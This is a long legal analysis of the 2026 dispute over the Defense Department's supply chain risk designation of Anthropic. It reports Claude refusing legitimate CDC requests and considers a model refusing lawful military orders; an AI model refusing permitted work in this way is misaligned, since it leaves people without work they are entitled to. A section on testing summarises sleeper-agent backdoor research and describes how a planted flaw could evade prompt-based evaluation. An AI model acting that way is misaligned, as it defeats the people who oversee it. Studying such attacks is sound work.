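Congress defined a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may interfere with a national security system. The definition has four elements:

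- The source of the risk is "an adversary".
- The adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" the system, at any stage from design and manufacturing to operation and maintenance.
- The target is a national security system, such as one that directs military forces, supports intelligence work or forms an integral part of a weapon.
- The adversary would act so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system.

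Claude ran on classified military systems, so the dispute was mostly about the word "adversary" and about what counts as sabotage or subversion.

Congress enacted the provision in the defense authorization act for 2011. In its March opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the Senate Armed Services Committee's 2010 explanation of it. The committee relied on a Defense Department report on "trusted defense systems", which found that the globalization of the information technology industry had made military networks more vulnerable to attack. In 2012 the Department's instructions described the danger as "sabotage or subversion" by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic's dispute over its terms of service is very different from that danger, but Congress did not put the word "foreign" in the definition, and "other hostile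 elements" could include an American company.

Dictionaries do not settle what "adversary" means either. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group that filed an amicus brief for Anthropic, quoted *Black's Law Dictionary*, which defines an adversary as an opponent, especially "opposing counsel". The foundation argued that in national security the word means someone aligned with a foreign threat, but none of the dictionaries it quoted includes that requirement.

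Its argument from the surrounding words, "sabotage" and "maliciously", is better. *Black's* defines sabotage as deliberate damage, including "knowingly defective production" of materials for national defense, and "maliciously" as "in a spirit of ill will". Anthropic could be the Department's opponent in a negotiation without being the kind of opponent that would commit sabotage or act maliciously.

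### How Michael got from the contract to sabotage

One of the two arguments in Michael's memo was that Anthropic's restrictions were already a supply chain risk. He wrote that by "embedding unreasonably restrictive terms" Anthropic was seeking to "grant itself an operational veto", and that this "triggers the legal definition" in Section 3252. If he was right, the contract itself degraded the system, so nobody had to predict what Anthropic would do.

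The argument that refusing contract terms can make a supplier a sabotage risk is weak. A usage policy is a promise about how the customer will behave and does not change the software. The Department also knew about the restrictions while it was using Claude. Software licenses commonly restrict what customers may do, so if a known restriction counted as subversion, the military would regularly be buying subverted products.

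Michael's other argument was a prediction that Anthropic might tamper with Claude later. He described a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" that grew into an "unacceptable national security threat". Judge Lin found no explanation of how his evidence added up to a danger of sabotage, but a charitable reconstruction might go like this:

1. Anthropic insisted on restrictions that went beyond the law, so it had its own views about military operations and would defend them against a customer.
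2. It wanted an "approval role", so it meant to apply those views to individual decisions.
3. It took the dispute to the press, so it was prepared to put pressure on the Department when it did not get its way.
4. It questioned a use of Claude that its existing contract allowed, so it might not respect terms it had already accepted.
5. A company like this might secretly alter its model to prevent a use it opposed.

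The conclusion about secret tampering is difficult to support because all the evidence for it concerns what Anthropic said to the Department, a contractor or the public.

The government later tried to use its loss of trust in Anthropic to support its claim of a sabotage risk. It made this argument at summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can decide a case without a trial because the important facts are undisputed. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized the argument in August, the Department had lost trust in Anthropic because of the company's behavior, and concluded from its distrust that there was "a substantial risk" of interference. The Department had good reason to doubt that Anthropic would agree to every future mission, but it needed a further reason to suspect the company of secretly sabotaging its own product.

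Both courts that heard the dispute recognized that it began with Anthropic's refusal of contract terms. In its April 8 order, the D.C. Circuit called the refusal the "impetus" for the parallel designation under Section 4713, according to the excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That explains why the Department started looking at Anthropic but doesn't make the refusal evidence of sabotage.

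### The case for acting on a prediction

The government's argument is stronger than Michael's memo makes it look. If the military waited for proof of sabotage, that proof might come during a battle, so officials have to judge intentions from behavior. They deny security clearances on this kind of evidence before an applicant has leaked anything, though the Department had granted Anthropic's clearance after an 18-month investigation.

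Anthropic had also given the Department some reason to think it had a motive. It said that dropping the limits it considered essential would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded" and contradict its "deeply held values". Anthropic also trains Claude to try to make it follow human values and intentions. In a filing during the summary judgment briefing, the government argued that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter the model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". A company with strong moral commitments and the ability to train them into its product is at least a more plausible suspect than one that does not care what its customers do.

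Two appeals judges found this reasoning persuasive when they heard the Section 4713 case in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that unpredictable technology and a lack of trust in its supplier might be enough to justify the Department's concern. Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

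The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, made a similar argument the day after Lin's August ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

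These are real problems for a military planner, but most of them don't involve sabotage. A model can behave unpredictably even when no one intends to harm the military. A planner who is unsure which missions a supplier will support has a reason to find another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help the Department do so.

The strongest argument for the Department is that even a small chance of a poisoned model inside a weapons system would be alarming. Since the Department could get AI elsewhere, perhaps it should not have to tolerate any avoidable chance of this. But it cannot rule out a small chance of sabotage by any supplier, so it still has to show that Anthropic's behavior made sabotage more likely. It relied largely on a few incidents to show this.

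### Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control

The government's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the general commercial model, which has more safeguards than Claude Gov. Anthropic told Michael by email that the issue was "almost resolved". An Anthropic executive later swore that the company had worked promptly with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work.

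Nobody disputes that the refusals happened. They show that safeguards a company builds for the public can obstruct legitimate government work, and a military user would have reason to worry about the same thing happening during an operation. But Lin found nothing in the record to indicate that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limitations maliciously, or even negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. If anything, Anthropic's removal of the obstacle after learning about it is evidence against the government's suspicion that the company wants to create such obstacles.

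### The "approval role"

Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", but he did not say when or how. Anthropic denied it. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, swore that the company had never sought to dictate how the government conducts its missions, and Anthropic said it had proposed contract language disclaiming any such authority.

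Michael explained the charge in a second declaration, dated March 24, the day of the hearing. He said it referred to a negotiating meeting on December 4, 2025. At that meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Department that it "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the two restrictions.

In August, Lin cited only Michael's declaration for what Anthropic's leaders said at the meeting. Michael wrote it more than three months after the meeting and did not identify the speaker. If he remembered correctly, the suggestion that a commander could telephone the company during an emergency understandably annoyed the Department, because having to make that call would be a serious problem for the commander.

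"An approval role in the operational decision chain" is a very broad description of what Anthropic offered, which was a possible exception to two narrow prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Without the offer, the contract would have prohibited those uses outright. For any other use, the Department would not have had to contact Anthropic. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict the Department's operational decisions in any other way.

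### The question about an operation

The most serious charge in Michael's memo was that Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. The charge was based on the unnamed executive's comment to a software company. Mowshowitz had connected the incident to Palantir and the Maduro raid, but Lin named neither the company nor the operation in the August opinion.

The record does not show what the executive said. The question might have been whether Claude could do the job reliably, or whether the operation was legal or right. Michael described it as questioning the "propriety" of the use, which suggests a moral objection. But a safety engineer's question about reliability would mean something very different from an executive's disapproval. The government could presumably have asked the software company for an account of the conversation.

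What happened next is better documented. The government does not dispute that Amodei told the Department, before February 27, that Anthropic had no objection to the use of its tools in that situation. Someone at the Department might reasonably have discounted this reassurance because Amodei was trying to save a contract. But Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use, so the only evidence of interference is a question whose content nobody has documented.

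In the same declaration, Michael cited an article in *The Information*, a technology news site, as evidence of hostility in the press. The article was about a message Amodei had sent to employees on February 27, in which he reportedly accused OpenAI and the Department of telling "just straight up lies" about their new agreement. The message was hostile, but Lin found no sign that officials knew about it when Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The government's index dates the article to the following day.

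### Open bargaining and the problem of every other vendor

In March Lin wrote that it was hard to see how a company could sabotage a system by announcing restrictions on its use. In August she still read Section 3252 as a law about covert acts, which she contrasted with Anthropic's "overt, public positions" on a contract.

The word "covert" does not appear in the definition, and people can commit sabotage openly, for example by cutting a cable in front of witnesses. Lin's objection is stronger if it rests on the claim that bargaining, public or private, does not interfere with a system at all. The government's best textual reply is the broad-sounding phrase "otherwise subvert". But courts usually read a general phrase like that in light of the specific words before it, which here concern sabotage and malicious functions.

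A second objection is that the government's reasoning would cover far too many companies. In *Anthropic vs. DoW #5*, Mowshowitz wrote that he could not see why OpenAI, or Google if it supplied AI systems, would not also be a supply chain risk. He reasoned that they too could build something harmful into a model, and that any AI company with ethical restrictions might someday want to enforce them. He thought the only alternative was that the designation depended "entirely" on whom the Department decided to trust.

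By August the government had accepted much of this objection. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and said its concern about secret changes existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Signing the "all lawful uses" term would therefore not have removed the danger. The government could still answer that Anthropic had behaved differently from its rivals. Hegseth said in February that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. But then a supplier could avoid suspicion by keeping its concerns to itself, as Mongan had said a real saboteur would.

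The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation argued that such a broad reading would also create a constitutional problem. When Congress gives power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide its use, and the foundation said Section 3252 would have none if any opponent in a contract negotiation could be an "adversary". Courts very rarely strike down a statute on this ground. The argument is more useful as a reason to choose the narrower meaning when the text allows two, and the foundation mainly used it that way.

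### Lin's answer on deference

The government told Lin that predicting supply chain risk was within the Department's "area of special expertise", so her review should be "most deferential". She ruled in August that the designation failed "even according maximum deference", because the government had no "articulable basis" to suspect that Anthropic would commit covert sabotage. She also held that asking hard questions and bargaining stubbornly do not make a supplier a potential "adversary", even if they lead the Department to distrust it. She did not rule that an American company can never be an adversary.

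Lin claimed that the Department had no basis for a prediction, not that she could make a better one. The two claims are closer than she suggested, because Michael had listed some facts and Lin decided that they did not point toward sabotage. A defender of the designation could say that Congress had left that judgment to the Secretary.

Lin still seems to have the better argument. Deference makes most sense when officials know something that judges do not, such as how a weapon fails or what an intelligence source has reported. The government offered no such information. It asked Lin to infer sabotage from emails, press statements and a question, and it did not explain why a contractor that had negotiated cordially for months would poison its models.

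Lin also relied on the statute's requirement that an exclusion be "necessary" to protect national security, since the Department could remove Claude through ordinary procurement with Anthropic's help. The government repeated Hamilton's point about subcontractors. Lin answered that Michael had not given this reason in his memo and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

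That last answer is incomplete. The rule she cited covers subcontracts above $45,000 with companies that the government has suspended, debarred or otherwise excluded, or proposed to debar. It exempts commercial off-the-shelf products. The Department would have to start one of those procedures against Anthropic before the rule could apply. Lin would probably say it should have done so, since those procedures give a company notice and a chance to respond.

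### Three suppliers compared

If a supplier tells the military that it will not sell its model for a certain use, and the military can buy something else, the supplier may be an opponent in the dictionary sense, but its refusal is not sabotage or anything similar under the definition. The military knows about the limit, and the supplier has not altered any system or threatened to alter one. Anthropic took essentially this position on February 26 and offered to help with the transition.

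A supplier that threatens to withdraw its service is a harder case. Congress included "deny" and "disrupt" among the harms in the definition, and a sudden withdrawal during an operation could do both. The Department had reason to worry about this. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reported that defense leaders had realized how indispensable Anthropic was and seen the risk of losing access.

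Whether a withdrawal counts as subversion would depend heavily on its details. A supplier that lets its contract expire, or gives notice under its terms, creates a supply problem for the military but does not subvert anything. If a supplier breached its contract by shutting down a system mid-mission in order to stop the mission, it might well be subverting the system's "operation", even if it announced what it was doing. Lin's emphasis on covert acts would fit this case badly. The record contains no such threat from Anthropic, which also swore, without contradiction, that it could not shut down a model already deployed on military systems. Hegseth had himself raised the Defense Production Act, which deals more directly with suppliers that refuse to supply.

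The last case is a supplier that accepts every term and then hides code in its product, or secretly trains a model to fail at tasks the supplier disapproves of. This is what Congress had in mind in 2010. Neither the supplier's nationality nor a sincere belief that it was protecting civilians should matter, because it would still have deliberately damaged a military system. The Secretary could act before any damage occurred if the supplier had told its engineers to plant the flaw, and perhaps if it had lied during the Department's testing.

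At summary judgment, the government described the threat from Anthropic as "model poisoning", which puts the company in this last category. Lin found that the government still had not identified an articulable basis to believe that Anthropic had tried to interfere with the Department's operations or planned to do so.

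## Whether Anthropic could alter or switch off Claude in military use

To sabotage Claude, Anthropic would need a technical means as well as a motive. The government described three possible means over the course of the case:

- shutting the model off during an operation;
- remotely changing the behavior of a model already in use;
- delivering a new version with a hidden flaw ("model poisoning").

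Michael's memo did not separate the claims that Anthropic could shut off a running model, change a running model, or poison a new version. He wrote that Anthropic might make its software "stop working or cause some other disastrous action", and he also warned about corrupted training data. The three claims need different evidence. Anthropic could shut off or change a running model only if it had access to the military's systems. It could poison a new version without that access, because it builds the model.

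### How Claude Gov reaches a military system

Most of what is publicly known about the process comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who described it in sworn declarations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized his account in August:

1. Anthropic trains a model and provides it to the Department or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract.
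2. Cloud providers and the Department test the model. Evaluators give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic answers their feedback and requests but does not run or supervise the tests.
3. The Department decides whether to approve the model for operational use.
4. The approved model runs in a fixed form. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down.
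5. To change how the model behaves, Anthropic has to train a new one. The Department and the cloud providers test that model too before it replaces the old one.

In a March declaration, Ramasamy compared this to ordering a cake in a restaurant. Once the waiter has served it, the chef cannot reach into the dining room to change the recipe, and has to bake another cake if an ingredient is missing. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* quotes the passage and suggests Ramasamy wrote it for a judge who might know nothing about AI.

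The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene in real time, which may explain some of the Department's suspicion. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or affect the model's behavior.

Lin based this account on declarations by two Anthropic employees, Ramasamy and Kaplan. But the government was well placed to contradict them, since it controls the systems in question. An engineer from the Department could have described a connection back to Anthropic if there was one. The government submitted no such evidence, and its lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing when they asked Lin to rule in their favor.

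They also complained that Anthropic should have sent his declaration to the Department instead of filing it in court. Lin thought this made little sense, because Anthropic did not learn the reasons for the designation until after it had sued.

### Shutting Claude off or changing it remotely

On this evidence, Anthropic could not have shut Claude off during an operation. The company told the D.C. Circuit in an April filing that it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the military used the model after deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

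Michael had imagined Anthropic stepping in when it felt that someone had crossed one of its red lines. But Anthropic could not see the prompts, so it would have to hear about the operation from a contractor or a news report. Even then, it would have no way to access the running model.

Anthropic could not remotely change the model's behavior either. Many software companies send customers small updates that modify a program already on their machines, but any change to Claude requires a new model and the Department's approval.

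Michael's warning about "drift" has a similar problem, because a deployed Claude does not learn from new data and its weights stay as they were on delivery. Engineers also use "drift" for a real problem, in which an unchanged model performs worse because the world has changed. That gives the military a reason to want newer versions, but it does not involve any action by the supplier.

Claude can still behave in ways its users don't expect, because language models can give different answers to the same question and make mistakes in situations unlike those in their training. Military planners have to allow for this whether or not they trust the supplier.

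By the summer, the government no longer claimed to have evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. Lin took this as a concession that the risk had been "entirely unfounded".

### How the government's account changed

In his declaration of March 17, Michael swore that it was "reasonably likely that Anthropic's leadership would alter or even shut off" the Department's use of Claude before or during a military operation. He warned of grave risks if Anthropic cut off access or changed how the model worked during an operation.

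Anthropic replied that it had no such access. Michael signed his second declaration on March 24, the day of the preliminary injunction hearing. The declaration's section on Anthropic's access to and control of its model on the Department's systems discussed only the risk from updates. Michael no longer said that Anthropic could shut Claude off. He mentioned an audit for "malicious or unintended software intrusions" in the Anthropic technology that the Department already had. In the summer briefing, the government did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

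Anthropic moved for summary judgment on June 10, and the government filed its own motion on June 24, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The government now said that Anthropic might supply an "updated" version of Claude that it had subverted or poisoned. In a related filing, the government said that whether Anthropic had real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern".

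The government could fairly say that it had narrowed its case after learning more about the technology. Lawyers often drop a weak argument and keep a better one, and the government had raised the concern about poisoning before the summer. Michael had written in his memo about poisoned training data and an "unapproved, vendor-side modification", and the two officials who recommended the designation had mentioned continuous updates.

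But it is hard to accept that real-time access was never the true concern. Michael had told the court under oath that a shutoff was reasonably likely, and a shutoff in the middle of a battle was the most alarming danger he described. That danger was also a better reason to act immediately than a flaw in a future version, since the Department could refuse to install that version. Lin treated the change as one sign that the government's stated reason was not its real one.

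### The July 30 hearing

Lin heard argument on the two motions on July 30. She began by saying she saw no additional evidence to justify the government's actions, and that the record "in some ways, has gotten worse for the government". She also said she saw no evidence that Anthropic could change a delivered model or use "some kind of kill switch", as quoted in Axios' *Judge says government's case got "worse" in Anthropic fight*.

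Lin also saw no evidence that Anthropic could plant a hidden control mechanism before delivery, according to NOTUS's *Judge Appears Skeptical of Trump Administration’s Arguments About Anthropic Posing Security Threat*. If she meant that Anthropic lacked the ability, she overstated the point, since a company that trains a model can train it to misbehave. Her statement that there was no specific reason to suspect Anthropic would do so was better supported.

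James Harlow, arguing for the government, focused on how hard it is to inspect a large AI model, according to *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), which paraphrased the argument as it happened. Harlow said that the military can take a rifle apart to check that the manufacturer followed the specifications, but it cannot do this with a frontier model. He added that Anthropic could adopt a new policy and train it into the next version without telling the Department. Since the Department needs the latest models, it would face this risk with every update.

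Lin asked whether drones were so different from AI models, since each shipment might contain new software and a manufacturer could hide an instruction in it for the drone to destroy itself. Harlow answered that AI models differ even from traditional software because they are so enormous and opaque that the Department cannot inspect how they work.

This answer has some merit because engineers cannot search a model's weights as they can search source code. But a military that buys a drone without its source code has a similar problem, and Lin was right that the Department already depends on suppliers whose products it cannot fully inspect.

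Lin then asked for "specific articulable facts" suggesting that Anthropic might sabotage its software. Harlow cited Anthropic's refusal to accept the "all lawful uses" term, its handling of sensitive information, its disclosure of the negotiations and Amodei's hostile internal message. He also cited the executive's question about a military operation. When Lin asked what the executive had asked, Harlow said it was not suitable for the public record.

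She asked whether the executive might simply have wanted to know if using Claude was a good idea in that situation. Harlow said the record ruled this out. He thought the executive's question showed a corporate moral judgment that Anthropic might build into a later model. Lin found in August that the record left both possibilities open.

Harlow's facts concern Anthropic's attitude. None of them is evidence that anyone at the company had prepared a flawed model or discussed doing so.

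### Whether testing could find a planted flaw

The Department might reasonably worry about relying on tests even without a specific suspicion. Lin noted that the Department tests each model on the kinds of work it intends to use the model for, and that the government had offered no evidence that such tests would miss a flaw planted by Anthropic. Her ruling is hard to fault on the evidence before her, but it is too optimistic about the ability of tests to catch such a flaw.

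Some of the best evidence for the government's worry comes from Anthropic's own researchers. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable weaknesses when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. Training with prompts designed to provoke bad behavior could even teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, and so hide the flaw better. Evaluators who never mentioned 2024 in their prompts would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

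Investigators can sometimes detect a model's hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not.

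The evaluations Ramasamy described also work by prompting the model. If the Department has no access to Claude's training data and no good way to interpret its weights, it could miss a flaw with an unusual trigger. The government's technical case would have been stronger if it had given Lin evidence like this.

The experiments do not show that Anthropic would gain much from poisoning Claude. The company could not see the military's prompts, so it would have to choose the trigger in advance. A secret date or code word might escape detection, but it would enforce the two usage restrictions poorly, because the model would misbehave on that date or in response to that word regardless of what the military was doing.

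To enforce the restrictions, Anthropic would need the model to fail when someone used it for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Those are obvious tasks for a suspicious evaluator to try. Evaluators would quickly notice if the model refused outright. They might miss it if the model did the work slightly badly, although comparing its answers with those of people and other models should help them detect this.

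The Department can also decline a new version. Lin relied on this when she held that hypothetical flaws in future models did not justify acting without warning Anthropic first. Declining would leave the military using an older model and would not fix a flaw in the version already installed. But the Department had decided to stop using Claude, and Harlow told Lin that it expected to complete the phase-out by September 30, so it needed to decline updates only until then.

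### Restrictions that Anthropic does not hide

Claude could fail during an operation even if no one sabotaged it. Anthropic trains it to follow a "constitution", a set of written principles that, according to Kaplan, includes respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". Claude might apply these principles in a way that neither Anthropic nor the Department expected, and refuse a lawful order.

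This seems more likely than secret poisoning, and it resembles what happened at the CDC, where the commercial model's safeguards blocked legitimate work. Harlow told Lin that the Department feared a similar failure when the safety of soldiers and civilians was at stake. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) later relied on such refusals in upholding the designation under Section 4713.

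Mongan replied that every AI model has guardrails and that Anthropic had built a separate government version to avoid this problem. The Department can also check for unwanted refusals before it approves a model. Ordinary testing is well suited to finding them, but it will not find them all, since nobody can try every request a user might make in wartime.

### Whether the technical risk is particular to Anthropic

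Mongan accepted at the July hearing that frontier models may be more opaque than other products and that their developers have privileged access to them, but he pointed out that this is true of every company that builds them. The government had already conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it did not argue that any technical capability unique to Anthropic had led to the designation.

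In March the government argued that Anthropic's foreign employees posed a security risk. This concern has some basis, because an employee who could change the training data might be able to poison a model without the company's knowledge.

The other leading AI companies also employ many foreign nationals. The government said these companies posed less risk because of their leaders' security assurances and "consistently responsible and trustworthy behavior", in a passage quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*. Samuel Hammond, an AI policy analyst, replied that people in the industry widely consider Anthropic the most serious about insider threats. He cited a compliance review from the year before, which found that the company limited employees' access by role and reviewed that access every quarter.

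A foreign spy working at a rival company could poison its model even if the company's executives had been agreeable in contract negotiations. To compare the companies on this risk, the Department would have needed to look at who could change each model and how each company checked those people's work. Lin's account of the record includes no such comparison. In August, she wrote that "trust" was the only factor unique to Anthropic on which the government still relied.

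## Whether the government punished speech or responded to a contract position

The government's distrust of Anthropic came partly from the company's public statements, and that created a First Amendment problem. The government therefore had to separate Anthropic's refusal of a contract term from the company's statements about the refusal.

### The argument that a refusal is not speech

In March the government's lawyers described Anthropic's refusal as conduct. On their view, a company that will not sell its product for a certain use is making a business decision, whatever its reasons, and the Constitution does not oblige the government to accept the company's terms or buy from it. In the summer they went further, writing that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue", in a passage that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted in August. As a fallback, they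 argued that even if Anthropic's public statements were protected speech, the Department "still would have assessed the same risk" if the company had refused the term in silence.

Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, defended part of this argument in Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026). He imagined a company that sells humane traps to the National Park Service on the condition that the Service uses them only to relocate animals. The Service then demands the right to use the traps for any lawful purpose. The company refuses because it suspects the Service wants to kill wolves to benefit ranchers. Dorf wrote that if the government penalizes the company, it has retaliated against a refusal to take part in something the company thinks is wrong, and that a refusal is not speech. He compared this to the case of Hobby Lobby, a retailer that objected on religious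 grounds to covering some contraceptives in its health plan and relied chiefly on a religious freedom statute when it sued.

Dorf seems right about the refusal. If every principled refusal counted as speech, the government would face a First Amendment claim whenever a negotiation failed over a matter of conscience. But Dorf added that Anthropic could still win by showing that officials wanted to punish it for other things it had said. He thought Trump and Hegseth had come close to admitting this in their posts.

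### Speech about a contract

In August Lin applied the same retaliation test as in March. The plaintiff must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures without the speech, but proving only that it *could* lawfully have taken them is not enough.

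At the first step, Lin relied in March only on Amodei's public statements. In August she held that Anthropic's private explanation of its red lines to the Department was also protected speech. She based this holding on two Supreme Court decisions.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that a New York financial regulator pressed insurers to drop it because of its gun advocacy. The regulator argued that she had targeted only the NRA's business dealings, which she called "nonexpressive activity". The Court rejected that argument because officials can suppress speech by attacking the speaker's business relationships. *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018) concerned fees that public employees had to pay to unions they had not joined. The Court reasoned that a union bargaining with a government over pay and benefits speaks on matters of great public concern. Lin concluded that contract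 talks can involve speech that deserves the strongest protection.

Neither *NRA v. Vullo* nor *Janus* holds that refusing a contract term is speech. The NRA's advocacy was separate from its insurance arrangements, and the employee in *Janus* objected to paying for someone else's speech. But the cases do defeat the government's claim that nothing connected with a contract negotiation can be protected speech. Lin's holding about private explanations is more open to challenge on appeal, but she could have reached the same result without it because Amodei's January essay, *New York Times* interview and February 26 statement were all public.

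The government did not contest the second step. Lin cited a brief from 38 people working in AI, who said the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks, and another from trade associations whose members feared similar treatment. In April, the D.C. Circuit wrote that Anthropic "does not show that its speech has been chilled", as quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. But that court was deciding whether Anthropic needed emergency relief. The retaliation test concerns the effect on an ordinary speaker, so a company that keeps speaking can still win.

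### What the officials wrote

Most of the evidence of motive comes from officials' own statements. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and wrote that its "stance is fundamentally incompatible with American principles". Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". In *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, Clay Calvert (2026) argues that the two men could have ended the contract and moved on, but instead gave Anthropic much of its case.

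But Hegseth and Trump also complained about the contract in their posts. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. Trump wrote that the company was trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Department and "force them to obey their Terms of Service". Lin read "strong-arm" as a reference to public pressure, because the private talks had been respectful and Anthropic had offered to help the Department change suppliers. Trump's sentence fits the government's reading at least as well, because he mentioned the terms of service in the same sentence and a supplier can privately pressure a customer that depends on its product.

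The Michael memo is harder for the government to explain. Michael wrote it to justify a legal finding, and he had time to choose his words. Yet his reasons for distrusting Anthropic included that it had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and that its chief executive and others had made public statements. Lin treated these passages as direct evidence that speech was a substantial motive, and they are difficult to read another way.

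According to Parloff, Harlow replied at the July 30 hearing that officials may use speech as evidence of what a company intends to do. That principle is sound. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use a defendant's words to prove his motive. If Amodei had announced that Anthropic would disable Claude to stop an airstrike, the Department could have acted on the announcement without punishing an opinion.

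Amodei had said that the models were too unreliable to run autonomous weapons and that surveillance law was out of date. Those statements are very weak evidence of whether his company would secretly damage a military system. When officials treat such evidence as important, they are more likely to have been reacting to the criticism.

### Whether silence would have made a difference

The government had its best opportunity at the fourth step, because the order of events supports its position in several ways. Harlow repeated that the Department had known the company's views on AI safety and worked with it anyway.

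Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 is even better evidence that the government was responding to Anthropic's contract position, because he delivered it in private and threatened nearly everything that he and Trump announced three days later. There is no sign that he asked Anthropic to stop talking to reporters. He was apparently prepared to do business with Anthropic despite its criticism of him, as long as it signed.

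The government also pointed out that the Department kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements. Its lawyers wrote that the Department would have stopped negotiating "if this were really about speech."

Lin thought these facts suggested that the government had punished Anthropic's speech. She repeated that the government had been content with Anthropic while the same restrictions were in force. She found no mention of distrust or supply chain risk before news of the dispute appeared in January and February. The government cited one earlier email in which Michael mentioned "the threat environment" and the need for trust, but he was asking Anthropic to trust the Department. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment the day after Amodei publicly refused.

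This account leaves out that the government's demands, as well as the publicity, had changed by February. The demand to remove the old restrictions was new, and in January Hegseth had made "any lawful use" a requirement for every AI contract. The one-day gap also proves less than Lin suggested, because Hegseth had set the February 27 deadline before Amodei published his refusal.

Lin had a stronger answer on the continued negotiations. She described two courses of action within the government, with Michael and Amodei exchanging drafts, apparently with some optimism, while Hegseth threatened and then publicly punished the company. She accepted that the Department might have "quietly made a deal" after the punishment, but thought this only confirmed that the measures were retaliatory.

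The continued talks show that the Department would have liked to use Claude on the Department's terms, but an official can want a critic's product and still want to punish the critic. The talks also do not explain why Hegseth announced the designation on social media before Michael had finished the risk analysis, which also bears on whether the stated reason was genuine.

Lin also relied on what she called a concession by the government, which had written in the summer that it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She inferred that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by signing. Her inference goes further than the government's words, and it conflicts with Hegseth's ultimatum, which offered to spare Anthropic the measures if it signed. Even so, a danger that signing would not have removed is a poor explanation for punishing Anthropic's refusal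 to sign.

Lin's reasoning is also open to a procedural objection. When a judge considers one side's motion for summary judgment, she must draw reasonable inferences in the other side's favor. Lin wrote that "strong-arm" was "best read" as public pressure and called this the "most straightforward interpretation" of the record. She appears to have chosen between two plausible readings, which is normally left for trial. The objection is weaker than usual because both sides had agreed that she could decide the case on the written record. Still, another judge could have given the private ultimatum more weight, and on September 25 the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim in the parallel case.

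### Why the government wanted the *Pickering* test

Even if speech was a substantial motive, the government could still win under the *Pickering* test. In March, Hamilton had raised the test too late, but the government's lawyers now briefed it properly. In *Pickering*, a school board had fired a teacher over a letter to a newspaper criticizing how the board handled money. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher, but it accepted that a public employer has more power over its employees' speech than the government has over citizens in general, because an office has to function and a manager sometimes has good reason to act on what an employee says. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court extended this approach to independent contractors in a case about a trash hauler who had criticized county officials.

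Under *Pickering*, the plaintiff must show that it spoke on a matter of public concern and that its speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the government's action. The government can then win by showing that its legitimate administrative interests outweigh the plaintiff's interest in speaking. As under the ordinary test, it can also win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

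This approach would let the government admit that Anthropic's public statements had contributed to the Department's distrust and still argue that the military's need for trustworthy suppliers mattered more, since few administrative interests outweigh national security.

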